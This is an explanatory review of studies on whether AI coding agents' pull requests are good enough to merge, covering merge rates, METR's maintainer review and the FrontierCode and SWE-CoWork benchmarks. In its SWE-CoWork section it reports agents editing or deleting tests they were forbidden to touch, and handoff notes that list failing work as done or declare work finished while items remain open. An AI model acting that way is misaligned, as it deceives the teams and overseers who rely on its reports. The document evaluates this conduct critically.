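A pull request's size has a modest effect on whether it is merged. If you picked one merged and one unmerged pull request at random, the unmerged one would change more lines a little under 60% of the time. Large changes take longer to review, and one maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review". Failed checks matter more, and each additional one is associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

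Many rejections depend on what else is happening in the project, which the agent may have no way of knowing. Watanabe and colleagues examined 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests and found no explanation for 59 of them. Eleven of the other 33 were rejected because someone had chosen a different solution, and developers had opened five only to trigger automatic checks. Three were too large and three were out of date. Only four had technical faults, such as bypassing the project's own method of storing data.

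That last kind of mistake resembles the duplicate month-end function in the booking software. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers point to existing code elsewhere in the project. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something in the project outside the change, though the method misses many such comments. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Comments on human pull requests followed a similar pattern, so the difficulty seems to come more from project size than from agents.

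For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by agents from projects with at least 500 stars. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected because of the project's workflow, for reasons such as duplicates and inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

The difference between Devin and Codex almost disappears when these causes are separated. In the 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, projects rejected 46% of Devin's and 29% of Codex's. But clear failures made up 24% of the Devin rejections they read and 48% of the Codex ones. Multiplying these rates gives a clear failure in about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. Even if every unexplained rejection were also the agent's fault, the figures would be 25% and 24%.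 The samples (153 and 113 rejections) are too small to show which agent was better, but Devin's much higher rejection rate is not evidence that it wrote worse code.

Merge rates can also overstate how well agents do on their own. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests, and in 15.4% of them a reviewer had asked for changes or made them. For Copilot, this happened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests.

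### What a merge rate measures

Many of the merges in the subset show only that a developer was satisfied with their own agent's work, not that a maintainer examined and approved a stranger's code. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening, and only 39.7% of all pull requests drew a review or comment from another account. Where Russo could identify the person who launched the agent, that person was most often an owner or member of the project. Judgments from maintainers who didn't know who wrote the code would be better evidence of its quality.

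Agents also differ in when they open a pull request. A Codex user can look at the finished change before deciding whether to submit it. Copilot opens a draft when it starts work, so its failed attempts remain on the public record. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which excludes Codex, lists lost sessions and pull requests without any code among the reasons for rejection. Those can only appear in the data if the pull request is opened before the work is done. Yu and colleagues found that 13% of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author line were merged. Most of these pull requests were drafts with a single commit.

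Checking an agent's work before submitting it can greatly increase the share of its pull requests that a project merges. If half of an agent's 100 attempts are good and its user discards 40 of the 50 bad ones, the project receives 60 pull requests and could merge 50 of them, or 83%. For an equally capable agent whose user submits everything, the share would be 50%.

Developers also choose which tasks to delegate, usually with some idea of what the agent can do. Documentation, dependencies and tests were the most common topics in the Python projects. Licence changes were among the rarest, but projects merged nearly all of them. Developers may have delegated only the simplest licence changes and checked them carefully, so the high merge rate doesn't show that agents are especially good at licensing. Tasks that developers expected an agent to fail never became agent pull requests, so merge rates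 are weak evidence of what agents can't do.

Pinna and colleagues suggest that lighter review might explain why documentation is accepted so often. A misleading sentence in a manual doesn't break the build, and a busy maintainer may only skim it. Rahman and colleagues' counts of human comments only partly support this. Documentation by Codex, Claude Code and Cursor drew fewer comments than their new features did, but documentation by Copilot and Devin drew more. The number of comments is also a crude measure of how carefully people review, since correcting a sentence is easier than explaining a design fault. The high acceptance rate for documentation probably reflects both easier work and a lower standard, and these data don't show how much each contributes.

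### Newer models, same merge rate

The figures for each kind of task come from 2025. AIDev has since grown to 7.7 million pull requests up to March 2026, but the best evidence on the models of mid-2026 covers only Claude Code and does not compare kinds of task. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) covers Claude Code pull requests from November 2025 to October 2026. In its main comparisons, developers merged roughly 92 to 95% of their pull requests within seven days. These rates are higher than most from 2025, but the sample is also different. About two-thirds of the pull requests were in the developer's own repository. In a sample of 2,019, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

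Hua also tested whether a better model gets more work merged. A US government directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used it. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades, the merge rate changed by an estimated −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

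The merge rate may not have risen after the upgrades because people mostly delegate work that the older model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 Anthropic staff, who mainly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, and the share of pull requests with failed automatic checks, which did not fall after the upgrades. Another possible reason is that a rate near 95% has little room to rise, especially when authors approve their own work. In either case, a model could become much more capable without its merge rate rising.

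On seven days in July and August, pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the weaker model, were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those that named Fable 5. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

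## Is code that passes the tests good enough to merge?

Code that passes the tests is often not good enough to merge, meaning that the project's maintainers would not accept it as it stands. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, even after allowing for how often they reject human work. Merge rates on GitHub could not show this, because developers often merged their own agents' work. METR's reviewers had no stake in the patches and did not know who had written them.

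### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers of Python projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025.

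The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR turned each patch into a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the original issue. A maintainer then accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

Some of the rules favoured the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. But it also assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. That would be unfair to the agents if good code often failed, so maintainers looked at 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

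Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted rate of 50%.

Before the adjustment, the average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the average test score. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. Those two gaps are enough to recover the averages themselves. If *a* is the share of tasks on which the patch passed the tests and *m* the share on which a maintainer accepted it, then

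$$a - m = 34.9, \qquad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *m* ≈ 23 and *a* ≈ 58. On 100 tasks, an average model from this group would pass the tests on about 58 and satisfy a maintainer on about 23, or about 33 after the adjustment.

The baseline is less certain than the rest of the calculation because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 29 at 80%, so there is a gap either way, but its size is less certain than the figure of 24.2 implies.

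The human patches also had an advantage. Most people revise a pull request after review, so these patches probably already addressed reviewers' comments, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A maintainer might also have recognised an old patch. METR says that it did not compare people and AI under equal conditions, and that the results do not show that agents are incapable of passing review.

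### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections by their main cause. The least serious was poor code quality, which covers long-winded code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Some patches broke other code in the project, which is more serious. The most serious were core functionality failures, where the patch passed every hidden test but did not properly fix the issue. A small share of rejections had no recorded cause.

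The mix of causes changed as the models improved:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 had hardly more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. It did pass the tests more often, and many of the extra patches failed review only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly by writing better code.
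- GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models on code quality.

A model can improve without getting much more of its work accepted, and a higher test score can mean more work for reviewers. Automated tests catch a failing patch in minutes, but a person has to read a passing patch carefully to notice that it doesn't fix the bug.

The core functionality failures are also the strongest evidence that maintainers aren't just being fussy, because in those cases the code was wrong and the hidden tests were incomplete. METR's progress ratings suggest the same. When METR counted as mergeable any patch that the reviewer rated more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that needed only finishing touches, and the rest came from patches that needed more work.

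METR also converted the results into time horizons.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5's 39-minute horizon is much shorter than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured on its own suite, but the tasks are different. The figures in the last column are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few tasks of those lengths, so METR had to extrapolate beyond its data. Still, using maintainers' judgment instead of tests as the standard cut every model's horizon by at least half, and GPT-5's by about 95%.

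METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether mergeability is falling further behind test scores or catching up with each model. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

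The study also used only one harness, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026. It is good evidence that test results differ from maintainers' judgments, but it only weakly indicates how much they differ for current models.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

For newer models, the most detailed evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

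METR asked maintainers to read finished patches. Cognition asks maintainers to list their requirements beforehand, then automatically checks every submission against that list. This lets Cognition grade thousands of runs, but the result is a prediction of what the maintainer would decide.

The next table applies Cognition's methods to the booking software whose monthly export leaves out the last day. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

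| What Cognition checks | How | In the booking software |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run hidden tests | The March export includes a booking on 31 March |
| Regressions and tidiness | Run the project's own build, formatting and style checks | The invoice page still works |
| The agent's own tests | Run them on the unfixed code, where they must fail | A new test fails on the old export |
| Scope | Limit which files the agent may change, and by how much | The agent leaves the payment code alone |
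| Code quality | Have a language model compare the change with the maintainer's written criterion | The export uses the existing month-end function |

Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code identifies the most useless ones without anyone having to read them. Suppose the agent writes a test that creates an export and confirms that the file isn't empty. That test passes both before and after the fix, so it can't catch the bug. A test that looks for the booking on 31 March fails on the old code, as it should. But a useless test can still get through if it calls a newly added function, because it will fail on the old code, where that function doesn't exist.

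Fixed hidden tests can also fail good code when a task is open-ended. A correct solution might call a function `month_end` where the test expects `last_day`. For these tasks, Cognition uses a language model to adapt the tests to the names and wording in the agent's code before running them. This keeps good code from failing over a name, but the model edits the tests after seeing the code, and a careless edit could hide a real fault.

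Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the change, such as a wrong result, a serious slowdown or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover matters such as readability, which affect the score but wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. If *w* is the weight of each criterion, and *x* is 1 when the change meets it and 0 when it does not, the score of one attempt is

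$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocker and score zero, and the other three score 90%, 80% and 70%. The agent's pass rate is 60%, but its average score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/5, or 48%. The average score can never exceed the pass rate, because no attempt can score more than 100%. An agent with a headline score of 45% therefore cleared every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts, and probably in more.

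Before Cognition accepts a task for FrontierCode, the task's author must test its grading criteria. The author tries to get a wrong solution past them, as a lazy programmer might, then writes a valid solution that looks different from the official one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality and confirm that their scores spread out. By Cognition's own count, FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

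### Two versions of the same warning

One of Cognition's examples comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The task is to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. The function should add the word "warning:" and print to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

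```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other programs may reject the file.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other programs may reject the file.\n";
```

A user sees the same text on the screen with either version, so both pass a test that compares the output. But the point of the task was to put all the warnings under the control of one function, and Opus 4.8 left part of them outside it. If the maintainer later decides to send warnings to a log file, changing `LOG_WARNING()` in the maintainer's version will move every warning, while the same change in Opus 4.8's version will move only the first line of each long warning and leave the rest on the screen.

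The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero however good the rest of it is. That is defensible, since a careful maintainer would not merge the patch, but it is also severe. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a one-line comment and the agent would probably fix the problem in a minute. The patch gets the same score as one that misunderstands the whole task, although the difference matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to use the agent.

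### Looking beyond the bug report

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and a higher standard than version 1.1. The tasks come from 55% more projects and include more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. The benchmark also has 43% more blockers. On average, the official solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines.

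The most important addition is a group of criteria that Cognition calls thoroughness. They cover what the code must do to be correct that the request doesn't mention, but that a good programmer would work out from the request and the existing code. In a typical case, the user reports a bug that also exists in a sibling path (parallel code that does a similar job), and a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

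Suppose the booking software also produces a monthly attendance report, which someone made years ago by copying the export code. The treasurer has complained only about the export. An agent that fixes only the export has resolved the complaint, and its code would pass tests based on the bug report. But the attendance figures are still wrong, and when somebody notices in a month or two, a developer will have to track down the same mistake again.

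Being thorough conflicts with staying in scope. An agent that fixes only the reported bug will miss the related one in the attendance report, while one that tidies up everything it finds will change files the maintainer wanted left alone. The agent should fix the related bug because it has the same cause as the reported one, but it should not rewrite the report's layout along the way. No simple rule about the number of files separates these cases, which is part of why this judgement is hard to teach or test.

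Most benchmarks avoid the difficulty by specifying everything the agent must do. Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work done through typed commands. In that task, the agent must speed up a graph library. The instructions list the cases the hidden tests will cover, the features the agent can leave out and the required speed-up, a factor of 5,000. The task takes great skill, but the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. FrontierCode's task descriptions are much shorter. In the first version, they were about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

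Even so, an agent can find everything it needs to meet a thoroughness criterion in the request and the code. The treasurer's wish for the export to match the invoices is harder to meet, because it may exist only in an email or in somebody's head.

### Current scores

The table gives the latest scores on FrontierCode 2.0. The November results come from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

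| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | Cognition, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | Cognition, October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | Cognition, October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | Cognition, October 2026 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | Cognition, October 2026 |
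| SWE-2 | 23.9% | Cognition, October 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | Cognition, October 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | Cognition, October 2026 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passes the tests on about 94% of SWE-bench Verified in Liu and Han's runs, but scores less than half that on FrontierCode. FrontierCode's tasks are also much harder, so this difference, unlike METR's 24 points, doesn't measure the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments. Difficulty alone can change these scores a lot. On the first version of FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, under the same rules.

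Small differences near the top don't mean much. If version 2.0 has about as many tasks as the first version, Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is about five tasks. Cognition also reports each model at its best reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before and while it acts. Picking the best of several noisy averages raises every model's score a little, and the effect is largest for models with more settings. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 ran at the "Xhigh" setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". The 14-point drop from GPT-6 Astra to Grok 4.7 is much harder to explain by these effects.

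More thinking does not always produce more mergeable code. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower at its "Max" setting than at "Xhigh", even though "Max" cost an average of $44.70 per task, compared with $6.72 at "High". Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at "Max" it cost $12.82 per task and scored about the same as Fable 5.2 at "High". The cost of a finished change is therefore more useful than the price per token when a team compares models' costs.

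### Whose taste is it?

Maintainers disagree about what good code looks like, so a criterion written by one of them reflects that person's view. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that Cognition's long review process makes subjective judgements more consistent and easier to trace, but does not make them objective. That seems right, because the standard also partly reflects the views of Cognition's researchers, who review each task with its author.

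METR's data give some idea of how much reviewers' taste matters. When maintainers reviewed human-written patches that their own projects had previously merged, they rejected about a third. The adjusted gap between the test pass rate and the reviewers' approval rate also varied by project, from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, though differences in the tasks could explain some of this variation. METR didn't measure how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch, because each patch had only one reviewer, even at scikit-learn, the only project with two.

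FrontierCode 2.0 may be stricter than the projects themselves. In 80% of its tasks, the official solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found rare cases that the original had missed. In one task, an agent auditing the merged code found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. These corrections make the benchmark more accurate, but they mean that some of the human changes would probably fail it. Cognition's table contains only models, so readers can't tell how close a score of 45% is to what experienced contributors would achieve on a first attempt.

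Variation in taste matters less to a team choosing an agent, because the team only needs code that suits its own reviewers. It can test this by having them read twenty or thirty of the agent's changes without knowing which agent or colleague wrote each one.

### Would better instructions close the gap?

METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the remaining code quality problems. An agent, like a new employee, will break some of a project's style rules if it has never seen them.

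FrontierCode is a partial test of this idea, because its prompts already include the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. In the jsonschema task, the guidelines specify which commands to run before submitting and where new tests belong. The best models still score below 50%, so written guidelines are not enough on their own, at least for tasks this hard. But the guidelines are general, and none of those for jsonschema cover multi-line warnings. One more sentence in the request would have prevented Opus 4.8's mistake.

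Somebody has to know to write the sentence, and a maintainer who could foresee every such mistake would already have done a good part of the work. Giving feedback after the first attempt takes less effort, since the maintainer only has to comment on what went wrong. Neither METR nor Cognition measured how much such feedback helps. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including reviews and revisions. Such a study would show whether the rejected half of the patches needed one comment each or a complete rewrite.

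### Cognition's interest in the result

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a stake in how people judge coding agents. Its benchmark, FrontierCode, does not seem to favor its own model, SWE-2, which scores 23.9%, a little over half of Opus 5.5's score. But Cognition may also have a stake in how other companies' models score, because Devin can run on them and Cognition has commercial ties with some of their makers. Anthropic's models lead the benchmark, and in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story published in July, Silas Alberti of Cognition, one of FrontierCode's creators, recommends Claude Fable 5 for unattended overnight work. These ties don't show that the scores are biased, but they are a good reason to want someone else to check them.

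Outsiders can't easily do that. When Cognition launched the benchmark, it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then learn the answers in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists scores for the previous version, but it takes them from Cognition's own leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Other organisations have reached similar conclusions with their own tasks. Snorkel AI, which also builds benchmarks commercially, tests agents on work meant for senior engineers and requires solutions to be both correct and in good taste. The leading models on its list, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fail more than 65% of the time. Epoch AI has no coding agent to sell. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Those tasks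 aren't pull requests, so they provide little evidence about FrontierCode's exact scores, but they make it less likely that Cognition's methods or interests explain the low scores.

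## What happens when requirements are scattered or change?

A careful agent can work out FrontierCode's unstated requirements from the existing code, but not a rule that only a colleague knows or one that the user hasn't thought of yet. On jobs with such rules, the leading agents of late 2026 build most of what people want but seldom all of it. Giving them every requirement at the start improves their code, but they don't complete many more jobs.

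### A simulated company with 26 colleagues

The most detailed evidence comes from *SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 development assignments, each in a different open-source project. The agent works in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and knows only part of what the agent needs.

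The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can also read the code, a project board, documents, old chats and past changes. The requirements for one assignment are spread across six colleagues on average. Some documents set out long-rejected solutions or contradict the developers' chats, according to *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* (Antipov, 2026). Colleagues may pass a question on to someone else or put off answering it. The agent has eight hours to work out what to build, write it, test it and leave a handoff note.

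Suppose the booking software needs refunds. An old document says that customers can cancel up to 48 hours ahead, the front desk changed this to 24 hours last year, and only the treasurer knows that refunds must appear in the same month's accounts. An agent that reads the document and asks nobody could write excellent code that still enforces the 48-hour limit and ignores the accounting requirement.

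The assignments are also large. Reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files, whereas a typical SWE-bench fix changes about 33 lines. To complete an assignment, the agent's code must pass every test of the new behaviour without breaking anything that already worked.

| Model | Tests of new behaviour passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
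| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each.

### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

An agent can pass most of the tests and still complete very few assignments, because one fault anywhere is enough to make an assignment incomplete. If a job has *n* requirements and the agent meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

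$$P(\text{all } n \text{ met}) = p^n.$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and each chance is independent of the others, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of meeting all ten. It would meet 90% of the requirements on average, but about two jobs in three would miss at least one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
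|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A small improvement in the average score can therefore greatly increase the share of finished jobs. When a job has ten requirements, raising the average from 90% to 95% increases that share by 25 points.

Real failures are correlated, because one misunderstanding can spoil several requirements at once. This concentrates the faults in fewer jobs and leaves more of the others complete. At the extreme, an agent that met all ten requirements on nine jobs out of ten and none on the tenth would have the same 90% average and finish 90% of its jobs. SWE-CoWork shows some of this clustering. An agent that met each requirement 63% of the time would complete about 1% of jobs with ten independent requirements, but the two leaders completed 7 to 8%. The comparison is rough because a requirement can have several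 tests and some assignments are much easier than others.

The payments company Stripe found a similar difference on a narrower kind of work. In November 2026 it published a benchmark in which agents write payment integrations, the code that connects a business to a payment service. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. A run with a 78.1% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass all five about 29% of the time. A developer who plans to finish the integration personally can get real value from one that is 78% right, but a shop owner who plans to use it as delivered needs to know how often every check passes, because an integration that loses refunds isn't ready to use even if it takes payments correctly.

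Requiring the agent to succeed every time lowers the figure again. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks written by working engineers and selected because they are hard for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra earned 63.7%, but on 80 of the tasks, none of the seven models tested earned full credit in all five of its runs.

### Where the requirements get lost

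Lei and colleagues traced individual requirements through Claude Opus 5.5's runs, from the first question to the handoff note.

Opus 5.5 was good at finding the right person. On average, 93% of its first questions about a project board item went to the colleague responsible for it. Some weaker models failed at this step. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned just under 2% of the requirements its colleagues held.

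But Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of those requirements. The 93% covers only the items it raised, so an agent can score well on that measure and still miss requirements it never asked about. Opus 5.5 also never went back for the answer in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, although Antipov says it had hours of working time left.

Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed because the agent knew the requirement but did not implement it correctly. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the assignment.

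The last losses came in checking. Of the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5's handoff notes listed as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. This may be the most harmful kind of mistake for a team. If refunds are listed as unfinished, a colleague can pick them up, but if they are wrongly listed as working, somebody may find out from an angry customer. Tests also don't help if the agent alters them. Cornelißen reports that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests.

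Much of this looks like poor bookkeeping. A harness could list the open questions and keep the agent running until it had dealt with each one, which might help with the forgotten follow-ups. That might not be enough, because in one project the agent declared the work finished while its own notes still contained eight unresolved items. A list also can't show that a requirement the agent has ticked off is wrong.

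These stage-by-stage figures describe one model. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified that model's behaviour from the logs, and the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory. The counts of failed tests are more reliable because they come from running the code.

### Giving the agent everything at the start

To find out how much the missing information mattered, Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both models' pass rates on tests of new behaviour rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed more assignments.

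Scattered information caused many of the test failures. GPT-6 Astra originally failed 37% of the tests, and giving it the full requirements eliminated over 40% of those failures. But nearly every assignment still failed because of the remaining faults. Even an agent that meets each requirement 79% of the time would complete only about 9% of jobs with ten independent requirements.

Asking colleagues may still matter, because an assignment with one missing requirement and one bug stays incomplete until the agent has the requirement and fixes the bug. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, since chance could easily move a count of eight completed assignments by two or three. The control did not include Opus 5.5, so it can't show how many more assignments that model would have finished if it had obtained the other 36% of the requirements.

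*Take It From Here* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which an agent takes over a project partway through. The agent has to work out from a long record of earlier conversations which requests still apply, then carry out a new one. Across six combinations of model and harness and 37 takeovers, agents delivered everything required in 4.95% of cases. When given the correct requirements, they did so in 8.11%. If each combination attempted each takeover once, those rates correspond to 11 and 18 successes out of 222 attempts.

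With the correct requirements, the projects still built in 96% of cases and passed the older tests in 91%, but they passed the tests of the requested changes in only 9%. The agents mostly left a working project that didn't do what the user had asked for, which a team would miss if it checked only whether the software still ran.

### Requests that grow during the work

People often don't know all their requirements at the start, so they try the first version and then ask for more. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 tasks of this kind from 34 projects. In one, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw asks for a menu that creates connected shapes. Once it works, the user adds a requirement that the connecting lines follow when someone drags a shape. If a line then stays where it was, the user reports a fault, which only asks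 the agent to meet that existing requirement.

Each task has two to eight stages, and everything the user has asked for must still work at the end. The researchers ran 12 models in Claude Code under three conditions, using the same final checks in each. A program sent the requests and fault reports and allowed the agent at most two corrections per stage.

| What the user does | Tasks completed, average of 12 models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra |
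|---|---|---|
| Gives all requirements at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| Adds requirements in stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| Adds them in stages and reports faults | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Agents did worst when they had the complete specification from the start. They got one coding session, while the others got a new turn at each stage and could concentrate on one addition at a time. The extra turns may explain much of the difference, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice to write everything down first. A developer with a complete specification can get some of the same benefit by giving it to the agent in parts.

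These completion rates are much higher than SWE-CoWork's partly because the tasks are smaller. By the last stage, the average task has about four groups of requirements. An agent that met each of four independent groups 88% of the time would complete about 60% of tasks, close to GPT-6 Astra's rate with the full specification.

When a stage failed its checks and the agent was told about the faults, it got everything right within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. When it fixed one requirement, another that the user had already stated was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Some of these requirements had never been met, and others had broken during later edits. The agent could still repair a leftover fault at a later stage, because only the final version counts towards completing the task.

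Making requests in stages and reporting faults can make up for a weaker model. Given a full specification, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 52.5% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 37.7%. With staged requests and fault reports, both completed 70.5%, and each needed about two fault reports per task. Correction has limits, though, since Tencent's Hy3 needed about four reports per task and still completed only 36.1%.

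The agent could have avoided few of the later requests by planning better. Of the 147 groups of requirements that users added after the start, 85 depended on information the agent could not have had earlier. Only 16 were both predictable and precise enough to build early with little risk.

### Users who change their minds

In Feng and colleagues' tasks, the user adds requirements but never withdraws one. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) simulates three less orderly users: one makes small, exact corrections, one gives vague instructions, and one changes the goal partway through. They are based on records of real sessions with coding agents, in which users pushed back on what the agent had done in 41% of their turns.

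A language model plays the user. It has the original task and the reference solution, reads the agent's changes after each turn and writes the next message. Another model checks that the message fits the role and still leads towards the solution.

So far the researchers have published only a pilot of 11 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. The agent passed all the target tests on two tasks with the exact user, two with the user who changed the goal, and one with the vague user. A difference of one task is no evidence that one kind of user is harder to work for, and we can infer little about current agents from such an old model.

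The one task that the researchers describe in detail, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, is more informative. Given the full bug report, the agent fixed the bug with a single line. With the vague user, it fixed the bug but also rewrote much of the surrounding code, which broke ten previously passing tests. The exact user noticed that the agent had put code in the wrong file and got it to move it. The third user switched to a different fix, and the agent adapted.

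Brehme and colleagues' method has trouble representing a real change of mind because it still grades the result with the original task's tests. The simulated user can depart from the original goal but has to return to it. But when the treasurer decides that the export should follow the invoices instead of the calendar, some of the old tests become wrong, and the agent has to work out which ones to change.

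### When the result is hard to test

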